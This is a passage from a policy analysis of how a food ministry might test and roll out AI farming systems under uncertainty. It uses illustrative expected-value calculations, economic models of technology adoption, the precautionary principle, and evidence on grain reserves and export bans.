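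In the invented country, suppose *v* is 5 percentage points of the harvest and *w* is 30. A trial of 1,000 farms in one season would have a standard error of 5.1 points. Including 100,000 farms that season would lower it only to 5.0, but spreading the original 1,000 over five seasons, with 200 farms in each, would lower it to 2.4.

Testing in regions with different weather can partly replace testing over more seasons. Ten regions whose weather has a pairwise correlation of 0.2 provide as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6, independent regions. At a correlation of 0.5, they provide only as much as 1.8. A small trial spread across all ten regions is therefore better than a large one in a single region. However, a fault that affects every region at once still counts as one event.

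### Randomised testing in an emergency

Randomised trials can be run during an emergency, although officials sometimes claim there is no time for them. The best example is the RECOVERY trial of Covid-19 treatments in Britain. Researchers at the University of Oxford drafted its protocol around 10 March 2020 and enrolled the first patient on 19 March. On 16 June, less than 100 days after the trial began, they announced that dexamethasone, a cheap and familiar steroid, saved lives.

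The trial was fast because it was simple. Doctors enrolled patients who were already in hospital, a computer assigned the treatments, and staff filled in short forms. The main outcome was whether the patient was alive after 28 days. The trial compared several treatments with a single group of patients who received only the usual care, so it needed less time and fewer patients than separate trials would have. An agriculture ministry could similarly test several advice services against the same comparison villages.

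*Dexamethasone in Hospitalized Patients with Covid-19* (RECOVERY Collaborative Group) compared 2,104 patients who received the drug with 4,321 who received usual care. The benefit depended heavily on how ill the patients were.

| Patients at the start of treatment | Deaths with dexamethasone | Deaths with usual care |
|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| On oxygen but not a ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% |
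| On neither | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

The drug prevented about one death for every eight patients on ventilators. It had no clear benefit for patients who needed no help with breathing, and may have harmed them. If doctors had given it to everyone in March, they would have saved lives but might never have learned which patients should not get it. The same trial found that hydroxychloroquine, which many doctors were already using, did not reduce deaths.

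If everyone in the trial's usual-care group had received dexamethasone, perhaps 120 fewer of them would have died (2.8% of 4,321). But nobody knew that then, and doctors had plausible reasons both for and against using steroids. After the trial, hospitals around the world could use the result.

Much of this method can work in agriculture, but some uses of AI take longer to test. New patients arrived every day and doctors knew the outcome within a month, so RECOVERY could collect thousands of separate results in one spring. Each place has only one monsoon onset a year against which to test a forecast. Pest diagnosis and aid targeting are closer to the hospital case, because new infestations and applicants keep arriving and some results come in within weeks. For those uses, a ministry could start a randomised trial after an emergency begins and still learn enough to help people in the same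 season.

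## Deploy, wait or deploy in part: the calculation

A ministry that reaches the sowing date before it has finished testing an AI system can deploy the system everywhere, wait a season, or deploy it in only some regions. The best choice depends on how likely the system is to fail and on how many regions the country can feed if their harvests fail.

### The three options in expected lives

This calculation uses the invented ten-region country again, and all its figures are illustrative. If the system works, it saves 1,000 lives per season in each region that uses it. If it fails, it fails in every region that uses it. The country's reserves can cover three failed regions, and each additional failed region causes 20,000 deaths.

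The expected number of lives saved is the average over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. If the ministry deploys the system in *k* regions (three or more) and the failure probability is *p*, then

*expected lives saved* = 1,000*k*(1 − *p*) − 20,000(*k* − 3)*p*

With three regions or fewer, the second term is zero because the reserves cover every loss. At a failure probability of 10%, the options compare as follows.

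| Illustrative option | If the system works | If it fails | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy in all ten regions | 10,000 | −140,000 | −5,000 |
| Deploy in three regions | 3,000 | 0 | 2,700 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is the baseline for the other two rows, so its zeros represent the deaths the country would suffer without the system.

Full deployment is the worst option even though it succeeds nine times out of ten. A minister who chose it would probably save 10,000 people and get the credit, so a good outcome is weak evidence that the decision was right.

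The table covers only one season. That is enough if, whichever option the ministry picks, it will know by next season whether the system works and can withdraw it if it doesn't. Later seasons are then the same under all three options, so they don't affect the comparison.

### Break-even failure probabilities

A break-even failure probability is the chance of failure at which two options have the same expected number of lives saved. For full deployment against waiting, it solves

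10,000(1 − *p*) − 140,000*p* = 0, so *p* = 10,000/150,000 ≈ 6.7%

For full deployment against deployment in three regions, it solves

10,000(1 − *p*) − 140,000*p* = 3,000(1 − *p*), so *p* = 7,000/147,000 ≈ 4.8%

The ministry should use the lower figure, because partial deployment is better than waiting. At a failure probability of 6%, a supplier could correctly say that full deployment would save an expected 1,000 lives compared with waiting, but deploying in three regions would save 2,820.

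The 4.8% threshold also applies to each extra region separately, because each region from the fourth to the tenth adds 1,000(1 − *p*) lives and puts 20,000*p* at risk. The best number of regions in this example is therefore either three or ten. A real country might do best with five or six, because regions differ and each additional failure probably does more damage than the one before.

### Sixty clean seasons or twenty

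To show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 4.8%, the ministry would need 62 past seasons without a failure, by the formula for a clean record. Even showing that it is below 6.7% would take 44 seasons, more than the 39 covered by India's monsoon hindcasts.

But a ministry that only wants to save the most lives on average doesn't need 95% confidence. The expected number of lives saved changes linearly with *p*, so only the ministry's average estimate of *p* matters. If it starts by treating every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, its average estimate after *n* clean seasons is 1/(*n* + 2), by Laplace's rule of succession. That falls below 4.8% after 20 seasons.

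The two standards can lead to opposite decisions. After 39 seasons without a failure, Laplace's rule gives a failure probability of 2.4%. Adding the illustrative 2% for faults that hindcasts cannot reveal brings it to 4.4%, just low enough for full deployment. The 95% standard would still rule out full deployment.

Neither answer is very secure. Laplace's rule starts from an arbitrary assumption, and the choice of which past seasons to count matters even more. If only five past seasons resemble the coming one, the rule gives 14%, and the ministry should stop at three regions.

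### Which input decides the result

The next table keeps the failure probability at 10% and changes one other input at a time. Partial deployment here means using the system in as many regions as the reserves can cover.

| Illustrative change | Full deployment | Partial deployment | Break-even between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5,000 | 2,700 | 4.8% |
| The system saves 2,000 lives per region | 4,000 | 5,400 | 9.1% |
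| Each uncovered failure costs 10,000 lives | 2,000 | 2,700 | 9.1% |
| Reserves cover six regions | 1,000 | 5,400 | 4.8% |
| Regions fail independently | 8,700 | 2,700 | about 23% |

Larger reserves save more lives, but they don't change the break-even between full and partial deployment, because they also let the ministry include more regions in a partial one. That break-even depends only on the ratio between the lives lost in an uncovered failed region and the lives saved in a successful one:

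*break-even* = 1 / (1 + *lives lost* / *lives saved*)

The ratio is 20 in the example. At a 10% failure probability, it would have to fall below 9 for full deployment to be the best choice. Estimates of lives saved can easily be wrong by a factor of four. If the true figure is between 250 and 4,000 per region, the break-even failure probability is between 1.2% and 17%.

The last row of the table changes the result most. Each region still has a 10% chance of failure, but the failures no longer have a common cause. The chance that more than three regions fail together drops to 1.3%, and full deployment goes from the worst option to the best. Full deployment is dangerous in the original example because one fault hits every region at once.

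This suggests a fourth option, in which the ministry uses one system in three regions and a competitor's in another three. If each has a 10% chance of failure and they fail independently, the expected gain is 4,800 lives, compared with 2,700 for one system in three regions. The reserves run short only if both systems fail, and using two is better than using one in three regions as long as the chance of both failing is below 4.5%. If the two always failed together, the expected result would be a loss of 600 lives. AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so the ministry would have to compare the two systems' errors before relying on this option.

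### The value of keeping an option open

The one-season comparison leaves out how an early decision affects later ones. If the failure probability is 4%, full deployment is the best choice for a single season, with 4,000 expected lives saved against 2,880 for deployment in three regions. The next table adds a second season, in which the ministry acts on whatever it has learned, and assumes that the reserves are full again by then.

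| Illustrative total over two seasons, at 4% | The ministry learns whatever it does and can withdraw the system | It learns whatever it does but cannot withdraw the system | It learns only by using the system and can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten regions at once | 13,600 | 8,000 | 13,600 |
| Three regions first | 12,480 | 12,480 | 12,480 |
| Wait first | 9,600 | 9,600 | 4,000 |

If the ministry can't withdraw a faulty system, full deployment goes from the best option to the worst. Being able to withdraw it saves an expected 5,600 lives, or 4% of the 140,000 people who would otherwise die in the second season.

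Economists call the value of such freedom "option value". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, Arrow and Fisher showed in 1974 that option value arises when a regulator is uncertain about the outcomes, may learn more later, and has at least one option that can't be undone. The regulator should then place extra value on the reversible options, even if it isn't averse to risk.

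In the example, this extra credit grows with the number of seasons. If a faulty system would stay in use for *T* seasons, the break-even between full and partial deployment is 1/(20*T* + 1), which is 4.8% for one season, 2.4% for two and 0.5% for ten.

A ministry should find out how hard the system would be to remove before arguing about percentages. It can stop sending text messages in a day, but it would need far longer to remove irrigation controllers after the manual gates have gone, or to rebuild an advisory service whose staff have left.

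The table is also based on the assumption that one season is enough to show whether the system works. That is reasonable for a fault present from the start, such as a wrong fertiliser dose. But a fault that appears only in a severe drought could stay hidden through many good seasons, so a successful first year would be a poor reason to expand deployment.

### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman make the most influential economic argument for going slowly in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). They model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster but may turn out to cause a disaster. If the disaster happens, some of the sectors using the new technology won't be able to switch back.

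As time passes without a disaster, people become more confident that none is coming. Each sector should switch once

*today's gain* > *chance of disaster now* × *chance of being unable to switch back* × *lasting loss if stuck*

The right-hand side shrinks as confidence grows, so adoption should start slowly in the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm, then spread to other sectors and speed up.

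Their numerical example assumes a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous. If it is, the disaster comes after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the technology then can't switch back, and the damage is between one and five times what each sector produces with it. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

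A better technology should sometimes spread more slowly, partly because it does more damage when it goes wrong. Faster growth also makes the distant future count for more, so a short delay matters relatively little. This result holds only when the damage is larger than the benefit, and only after an initial period. If the damage is small, faster growth calls for faster adoption.

The figures of 40 and 60 years rest on assumptions about a whole economy, so a food ministry shouldn't use them. Acemoglu and Lensman's finding about the order of adoption is more useful. They show that a government can improve on an unregulated market by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen. In farming, that could mean allowing AI forecasts now and autonomous irrigation later.

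Acemoglu and Lensman's argument depends on the assumption that people learn about the danger at the same rate however little they use the technology. That assumption often fails in farming. They acknowledge that early use might teach people something, and that faster adoption can be right if rules can prevent misuse.

### Learning by doing

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) makes the opposite assumption. In its model, people can discover harm only by using the technology, so they learn nothing about harm by waiting. The chance of noticing harm equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology.

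If people can reverse adoption, full adoption can then be right even when they expect the first period to do more harm than good, because what they learn pays off in the second. Let *b* be the benefit of adoption per period, *d* the damage if the technology is harmful, and δ the weight given to the second period. Full adoption beats never adopting if the probability of harm is below

(1 + δ)*b* / (*d* + δ*b*)

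Gans's manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but its payoffs lead to a plus. In the ten-region example, *b* is 10,000 and *d*, the difference between saving 10,000 lives and losing 140,000, is 150,000. If next season's lives count as much as this season's, the limit is 12.5%, almost twice the 6.7% for a single season.

The value of partial deployment depends on how much a small rollout can reveal. Suppose the failure probability is 10%. If three regions are enough to expose the fault, starting with three saves 11,700 expected lives over two seasons, compared with 4,000 for starting with all ten. But if three regions out of ten give only a 30% chance of exposing it, as in Gans's model, the ministry would still be too unsure to expand the next year, and starting with three would save 5,400 expected lives over two seasons. Over three seasons in that case, full deployment would save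 more than partial deployment, 13,000 expected lives compared with 8,100, but with a 10% risk of 140,000 deaths.

An error in the model itself, such as too low a nitrogen dose, would probably show up in three regions almost as clearly as in ten. Effects of scale, such as a glut or an empty canal, may not appear until most farmers follow the same advice. A ministry worried mainly about these effects has a better argument for a large rollout than a ministry worried about model errors, provided it can reverse the rollout quickly.

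Gans finds that if adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning makes people more moderate. Those who expected the technology to be good slow down, and those who expected it to be bad may adopt a little to find out.

Hindcasts and shadow runs are examples of what Gans calls lab learning, which doesn't require anyone to adopt the system. Gans thinks it may be the cheapest way to learn but doubts it can reveal how people will respond to a technology in wide use. It would therefore make sense for the ministry to find what faults it can without involving farmers, then use a partial rollout to look for the rest.

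### An adaptive speed limit

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a firm that decides how far to scale up a technology in each period and learns both from the scaling and from the passage of time. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but its interests differ because it may take an outsized share of the gains or bear too little of the harm. The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants, so it looks for the rule with the best guaranteed result.

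The resulting rule is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm can scale up by each date. The regulator sets the cap by working out how fast it would scale up if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information, and adjusts the cap as it learns more. The firm may not exceed the cap, but pays no tax or penalty below it.

Their first theorem is that no other rule gives society a better guarantee across all the ways the firm might learn and all the interests the model allows. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, the regulator can't do better than follow its own plan. If the firm knows more, it may stay below the cap, for instance to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives. Society benefits from this too, because it has at least as much reason to be cautious as the firm does.

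The second theorem applies when the technology can take only a limited number of levels. Of the rules with this guarantee, the adaptive speed limit is then the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace partway through. This matters in an emergency, when officials come under pressure to rewrite rules they agreed on earlier.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), an earlier paper by the same two economists, combined a hard quota on experimentation with a fixed tax. Its model included only learning by doing.

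For the ten-region country, a speed limit could mean deploying in three regions this season and all ten next season if no fault appears. The supplier could always ask for fewer regions, and the ministry should take that request seriously because the supplier may have seen a problem in its own data.

Both theorems assume that deployment is irreversible, so the firm can hold the technology at its current level or scale it up, but never scale it down. This assumption fits a network of automated irrigation gates much better than a weekly text message. If a ministry can easily withdraw a system, it has less reason to hold back, as the two-season table shows, and the theorems no longer prove that a speed limit is the best rule. The theorems also do not determine where to set the cap, and Koh and Sanguanmoo leave that choice, and the question of who should make it, to democratic debate.

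### When learning first is not best

Two other models from 2026 set out when a pilot or a pause is worth its cost, and when it isn't.

Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, considers a company that can install an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait for better models. Tewari assumes that the pilot earns nothing directly, so it beats waiting only if it costs less than the value it adds to the later decision, for example by training staff or teaching the company how to measure errors. A polished demonstration is no better than waiting if it produces nothing the company can use with the next version.

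Installing the system at once is better than piloting it or waiting if it can absorb enough later improvements. In one of Tewari's numerical cases, a pilot is worth 0.117, waiting 0.014 and installing a hard-to-upgrade system at once −0.098, in arbitrary units. The model's formula implies that the system would have to absorb at least 48% of future progress for immediate installation to be the best option. Tewari works for a firm that invests in AI and describes the numbers as illustrative.

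A ministry's pilot saves lives while it runs, so it can be worthwhile when the ministry learns less from it. But the pilot should still leave behind things that will be useful even if the ministry changes supplier, such as lists of farmers' phone numbers, trained field staff and a way of recording sowing dates.

The other model deals with the most advanced AI companies. Some proposals for slowing them down are meant to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling while limiting the delay, so that a rival doesn't overtake them. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) shows that a regulator can guarantee both only if it knows a minimum rate at which safety research reduces risk. The paper's numerical example uses judgements by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, including a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Even with all computing power devoted to safety,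 meeting the ceiling would take at least 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30, so the ceiling and the deadline can't both be met if safety research is less than about 57% as productive as assumed.

A ministry makes the same two promises when it says a system will be both safe and ready by sowing time. If safe means a failure probability below 4.8% at 95% confidence, and only 39 past seasons are available, hindcasts can't show by sowing time that the system is safe.

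Gan also compares pausing early with pausing later. An early pause protects more of what follows, but researchers may learn more from a later, stronger model, a possibility Gan takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Waiting is better only if the later pause's extra protection outweighs both the protection lost in the meantime and any added danger during the pause.

| What happens to safety research | Best month to start a 12-month pause | Fall in risk if it starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
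|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity stays constant and nothing fades | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Productivity triples | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Half of early knowledge fades | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Productivity triples and half of early knowledge fades | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Waiting makes a noticeable difference only when both things happen, and even then the difference is just 3 points. These numbers don't apply to crops, but farm software has a similar problem. If a supplier is about to replace its model, tests of the current version may soon be useless. The ministry may then do better to save its testing budget for the new version, as long as farmers don't depend on the old one in the meantime.

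### The precautionary principle

Many governments have signed up to some form of the precautionary principle, roughly the idea that it is better to be safe than sorry, but the versions differ a lot. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The Wingspread statement of 1998 goes further by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. For a farm AI, that would come close to asking the supplier to show 60 clean seasons.

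*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues that strong versions of the principle forbid everything, which is the best-known objection to them. A ministry that deploys a system may cause a famine, and one that waits may let people starve whom the system could have saved. If a risk to health is enough to rule out an option, both are ruled out. Sunstein suspects that the principle seems useful only because people overlook some of the risks. They also feel losses more than missed gains. A faulty app that ruined a harvest would cause a scandal, but people would blame the drought for deaths that a working app could have prevented.

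Defenders reply that this objection is to a version few people hold. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most versions apply only to severe harms, and the dangers of acting and not acting are rarely equal. They aren't equal in the ten-region example, where full deployment could lead to as many as 140,000 deaths and waiting could lead to at most 10,000 in one season.

Philosophers have turned the principle into rules that need no probabilities. Maximin picks the option with the best worst case. It rules out full deployment but ranks waiting and using the system in three regions equally, since neither can cause additional deaths while the reserves hold. Using the system in three regions should be preferred to waiting because it also saves lives if the system works. Minimax regret picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The largest regret is 140,000 lives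 for full deployment, 10,000 for waiting and 7,000 for three regions, so this rule also picks three regions.

Expected-value reasoning and both precautionary rules support the same choice at a failure probability of 10%, but they diverge below 4.8%. At 1%, full deployment would save an expected 8,500 lives a season and partial deployment 2,970. The precautionary rules would still limit deployment to three regions, saving about 5,500 fewer expected lives a season than full deployment.

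That is a large loss to accept, and maximin doesn't always require it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, who defends the principle, limits it to cases that meet four conditions: nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, the dangers are realistic, and people care little about gains beyond what the safe option guarantees. An untested farm AI may well meet the first three, but it doesn't meet the fourth, because the extra gain is up to 7,000 lives.

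The best argument for precaution is that nobody really knows the 1%. Testing can estimate the probability only of failures that someone thought to test for. *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space* (2026) quotes a 2013 argument by Grant and Quiggin that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks will underestimate the downside of the option more exposed to them. In the example, if the ministry's tests suggest a 2% failure probability, another 2.8 percentage points from causes nobody has considered would make full deployment the wrong choice.

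Connections between systems make such surprises worse. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that when failures can spread from one system to another, even an ordinary cost-benefit analysis can support precaution. Counting expected deaths may also give disasters too little weight, because it treats 140,000 deaths in one year as equal to 1,400 a year for a century, although the first could bring down the government that has to organise the relief.

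Supporters of expected value can reply that the calculation can include all of this. They can raise *p* to allow for surprises and give extra weight to very large losses. They can also point out that waiting can bring surprises too, such as a drought much worse than the forecast or a port that closes. A ministry that counts unknown dangers only from the new system biases the calculation against deploying it.

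Sunstein later became somewhat more supportive of precaution. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) accepts that precautions against worst cases make sense when catastrophe is possible. This is partly because people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of truly catastrophic losses, and because politicians tend to put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later.

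*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the precautionary principle in international law obliges states to regulate AI because it could threaten human existence. A failed harvest in one country is a much smaller danger, so this argument does not settle what a food ministry must do.

The expected-value side seems right that a ministry can't avoid weighing probabilities, because its decision will imply an estimate of *p* even if it refuses to make one. But the precautionary side has the stronger argument about how to estimate *p*. A ministry considering deployment beyond what its reserves can cover should start from a figure well above the supplier's, and lower it only on evidence from seasons like the one ahead.

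## Reserves and other buffers against a failed deployment

In the ten-region example, a trial in three regions was safe because the country could feed three regions if their harvests failed. A real ministry has to work out how many regions it could feed, and it should check again just before sowing because reserves that were full when planning began may be gone by then.

### What each buffer covers

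The table lists costs and delivery times for five buffers in one region of the invented country. The region's million people would need six months of food if the harvest failed. All the costs and delivery times are illustrative.

| Illustrative buffer for one region | Cost | Time to delivery | Failure it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grain stock of 80,000 tonnes | $24 million to buy, then $4 million a year | One to four weeks | Any lost harvest, until the grain runs out |
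| Option to import 72,000 tonnes | $2 million a season, plus $22 million if used | Two to four months | A lost harvest, while ports and exporters stay open |
| Cash aid | $43 million if used | Days to weeks | Lost income, while markets still have food |
| Seed for 200,000 hectares | $8 million to buy | Days to weeks | Seedlings that die early in the season |
| Manual methods | $0.2 million a year | At once, if people have practised | An outage, or a system the ministry has switched off |

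Grain already in the country can replace a lost harvest within weeks, as long as the ministry stores it near the regions that use the system.

An import contract costs less to maintain but takes longer to deliver. WFP usually allows about 120 days to buy and ship food, but much less if it has bought the food in advance. A ministry can also pay for an option, which gives it the right to buy a set amount at a set price. Malawi bought an option on 60,000 tonnes of South African maize in 2005 and used it when prices rose (Dana, Gilbert and Shim, 2006, *Hedging Grain Price Risk in the SADC*).

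The country also needs foreign currency to pay for the grain. In September 2022, the International Monetary Fund began offering emergency loans to countries struggling with the cost of food imports, but it ended the scheme in March 2024. A ministry should therefore arrange credit before sowing rather than assume it can borrow afterwards.

Early cash payments reduced hunger in Bangladesh, and they can arrive sooner than imports. They also replace some of the income that farming families lose when their crops fail, but only stored grain or imports can help if the shops are empty.

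Spare seed is a cheap buffer against one plausible fault in an AI system, which is advising farmers to sow too early. Maize takes roughly 25 kg of seed per hectare, and a poor farm might harvest two tonnes from that hectare, so seed for a second sowing weighs little more than 1% of the crop it could save. It helps only if farmers notice the failure while there is still time to grow another crop, so the spare seed should preferably be a variety that ripens quickly. Buying it from several companies may not make it diverse. *Getting into the doughnut* (Paulus, Obersteiner and Ranger, 2025) notes that six companies control 58% of the seed supply, and the corn blight of 1970 showed that many brands can share one weakness.

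Manual methods let farmers carry on if the service goes down or the ministry withdraws it, though they can't bring back a dead crop. For monsoon forecasts, a ministry could simply print the weekly probabilities from the AI-free evolving-expectations model on cards and hand them out before sowing. A fallback for irrigation gates is harder to maintain because the ministry has to pay people to practise opening them by hand every season.

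### How much grain a rollout needs

The amount to store for each region is roughly

*grain needed* = *people* × *daily ration* × *days until other food arrives* / (1 − *share lost in storage*)

Food aid typically includes about 400 grams of cereals per person per day, with pulses and oil providing most of the rest. Feeding a million people for 180 days would therefore take a reserve of 80,000 tonnes of cereals, assuming an illustrative storage loss of 10%. If contracted imports could arrive within 90 days, 40,000 tonnes would be enough, and the ministry would save $12 million on the purchase. But if the port then closed, the region would run out of food halfway to the next harvest.

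The ministry should multiply this amount by the number of regions that will use the system, even if it expects few of them to fail, because a common-mode failure would hit them all. In the example, three regions need 240,000 tonnes. The country needs this grain in addition to its drought reserve, since a drought and a software fault can happen in the same season.

### Where the world's grain is

A ministry with small reserves may hope to rely on everyone else's. In November, FAO's *World Food Situation* (2026) forecast that world cereal stocks at the end of the 2026/27 season would equal 32.4% of a year's use, or about four months' supply. FAO has traditionally regarded 17–18% as the safe minimum. (Closing stocks are a season's low point, which probably helps explain why this is so much less than the figure of almost a year that Jehn and colleagues give.)

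The total looks less reassuring when broken down by holder. The table uses May forecasts from *WASDE* (2026), the US Department of Agriculture's monthly crop report.

| Forecast stocks at the end of 2026/27, in million tonnes | Wheat | Maize | Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 120.9 | 166.1 | 108.0 |
| India | 30.0 | in "everyone else" | 50.0 |
| United States | 20.7 | 49.7 | 1.3 |
| Other major exporters | 43.3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
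| Everyone else | 60.2 | 41.0 | 24.0 |
| World | 275.0 | 277.5 | 192.7 |
| World stocks in days of use | 122 | 77 | 130 |
| Stocks outside China in days of use | 83 | 41 | 78 |

By October the world totals had risen slightly, to 276.0 million tonnes of wheat, 280.4 million of maize and 198.5 million of rice, according to USDA's *World Agricultural Supply and Demand Estimates* (2026). These figures are inexact, as FAO's forecast for rice is 216.5 million tonnes, 9% more than USDA's.

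China holds 53% of stocks of the three crops combined, about 395 million tonnes, but USDA expects it to export only about 3 million tonnes of them all season. Most of that grain is therefore effectively unavailable to poor importers. The major exporters hold much smaller stocks relative to demand. FAO's 2025/26 forecast put world stocks of coarse grains (maize, barley, sorghum and similar crops) at 23.6% of use, but the major exporters' stocks at only 12.9% of what they use and export.

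Some of the exporters' grain is also stuck behind the blocked Black Sea ports. According to Good, Ukraine's wheat stocks should reach 13.1 million tonnes by the end of the season, two and a half times last year's level, and Russia's should be the highest since 2001. A ministry shouldn't take the resulting rise in world stocks as a sign of safety.

Importers also need the right grain. Most people in southern Africa eat white maize, but most of the maize on the world market is yellow. Rice is getting more expensive even though reserves are large. Its international price rose 4.8% in November alone, and FAO's chief economist excluded rice from a fairly encouraging outlook.

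Nigeria grows almost no wheat, and USDA expects it to end the season with 470,000 tonnes, enough for 28 days. Bangladesh, which imports nearly nine-tenths of its wheat, has enough for 70 days. If imports stopped, Nigeria would run out of wheat long before 120 days, however large world stocks were.

The total leaves out grain that could be diverted from animal feed. Animals eat four times as much coarse grain as people do, according to FAO, and farmers could free some of it by slaughtering part of their herds early. But the importer would have to outbid livestock farmers in richer countries for it.

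### What export bans did to prices

Governments often respond to shortages by restricting food exports. Martin and colleagues count three world food price crises in the past two decades: one in 2008 centred on rice, one in 2010–11 centred on wheat, and one in 2022 after the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Harvest failures in poor countries were not the main cause of any of them, so these crises are little evidence of how well trade would cope if harvests in poor regions failed together.

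An export ban keeps grain in the country and lowers its price there, but leaves less for everyone else. Importing countries often add to the problem by cutting tariffs to protect their own consumers, who then buy more of what is left. Each policy looks sensible to the government that adopts it, but if they all do this, the world price rises until most of the protection is gone, and countries that can't afford such policies pay the higher price.

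The effect in 2007–08 seems to have been large. Martin and Anderson (2012), in *Export Restrictions and Price Insulation during Commodity Price Booms*, estimated that such policies caused 45% of the rise in the world rice price between 2006 and 2008 and almost 30% for wheat. These shares depend on how strongly farmers and consumers respond to prices, which is hard to measure. But the price of Thai rice roughly tripled in about six months with no major rice harvest failure, which is hard to explain without the bans and the panic buying that followed.

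Reserves may have helped to end that crisis. Japan held more than a million tonnes of imported rice that its people hardly ate, and in May 2008 news emerged that the United States would not object if Japan sold some of it abroad. Prices soon began to fall, although Japan shipped hardly any of the rice. New harvests were arriving at about the same time and some exporters were relaxing their restrictions, so the fall can't be attributed to the news alone. Still, traders have less reason to hoard when they know that a large reserve could reach the market.

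In May 2022, India banned wheat exports after a heatwave damaged the crop. Hoskins (2022), cited by Martin and colleagues, found that the ban lowered wheat prices in India and raised them elsewhere. Wheat futures in Chicago rose by almost 6% on the next trading day, although India had been a fairly small exporter. By August, wheat cost about as much as it had before the invasion of Ukraine, so the damage from this ban was probably short-lived.

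FAO reported in November 2025 that export restrictions on staple crops were easing, notably in Argentina, India and Russia, and India had lifted its wheat export ban by May 2026, according to USDA (2026). A ministry shouldn't treat this easing as permanent. India holds 50 million tonnes of rice, nearly as much as the world trades in a year, but it also had plenty in 2023, when it banned exports of ordinary white rice as El Niño was developing. Prices in Thailand and Vietnam rose to their highest in about 15 years.

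### The ten regions with empty reserves

Suppose that last year's drought has emptied the reserves of the invented country, and exporters have stopped selling. Every failed region now costs 20,000 lives, including the first three. With the same illustrative 10% chance of failure, deployment in three regions gives

3,000 × 0.9 − 60,000 × 0.1 = 2,700 − 6,000 = −3,300

The trial, which was expected to save 2,700 lives, is now expected to lose 3,300, even though the system is no worse and the ministry has chosen the same number of regions.

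A food emergency may well make good advice more valuable, but in this example doubling the benefit is not enough to justify deploying the system.

| Illustrative deployment in three regions | Expected lives saved if it works | Expected lives lost if it fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserves cover three regions | 2,700 | 0 | 2,700 |
| Reserves are empty | 2,700 | 6,000 | −3,300 |
| Reserves are empty and the benefit doubles | 5,400 | 6,000 | −600 |

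The benefit would have to be 2.2 times as large for the trial to break even. At the original benefit, even a smaller trial would lose an expected 1,100 lives per region. The expected-value calculation favours waiting if the probability of failure is above 4.8% and deploying in all ten regions if it is lower, so the cautious middle option of a limited trial existed only because of the reserves.

The emergency that makes an AI system valuable can also remove the buffers that made a fast trial safe. A ministry that remembers a successful trial from a good year could easily miss this, because the software has not changed.

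Reserves can also run out after the farmers have sown. Let *J* be the chance that the system fails and the reserves are empty in the same season. For three regions at a 10% chance of failure,

*expected lives saved* = 2,700 − 60,000*J*

The trial is worthwhile only if *J* is below 4.5%. If drought empties the reserves in 30% of seasons and has no effect on the software, *J* is 3% and the trial still saves an expected 900 lives. But if the system fails in a third of droughts and at no other time, *J* rises to 10%, even though the overall failure rate is still 10%. The trial then causes an expected net loss of 3,300 lives, the same as if the reserves were always empty. So a ministry needs to know when a system tends to fail as well as how often.

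Other buffers can sometimes make up for missing grain. If early detection and a second sowing would prevent more than 55% of the deaths from a failure, a trial in three regions would be worthwhile even with empty reserves. They might prevent that many if the failure is a bad sowing date, which farmers can see within weeks, but would not if a fault ruins the crop just before harvest.

Malawi went through something similar without any AI. In *State of Disaster* (2002), Stephen Devereux describes how the country sold almost all of its 167,000-tonne grain reserve shortly before a poor maize harvest in 2001. Officials overestimated the harvest of cassava and other root crops, so they were slow to see the shortage, and the maize they then imported arrived late. Estimates of deaths range from several hundred to several thousand. The empty reserve, the bad forecast and the slow imports would each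 have been much less dangerous alone.

### The case against large public stocks

Economists have good reasons to doubt that every government should build enormous reserves, even if reserves make trials safe. Stored grain rots, attracts insects and ties up money that could pay for clinics or roads. Officials may sell it to their friends, or release it too late because they fear a worse year to come.

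Large public stocks also distort markets. If traders expect the government to sell cheap grain whenever prices rise, they have little reason to store their own, and public grain may merely replace private grain. India's stocks are ample largely because the government guarantees farmers high prices for wheat and rice, according to USDA. A country can therefore end up storing whatever farmers sell it rather than what it would need in an emergency.

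The worst recent example is Thailand, where the government bought rice at up to 50% above the market price from 2011 to 2014, hoping that world prices would rise. But other exporters sold more, and the government was left with about 18 million tonnes of rice, some of it spoiled, and losses of more than 500 billion baht (around $15 billion).

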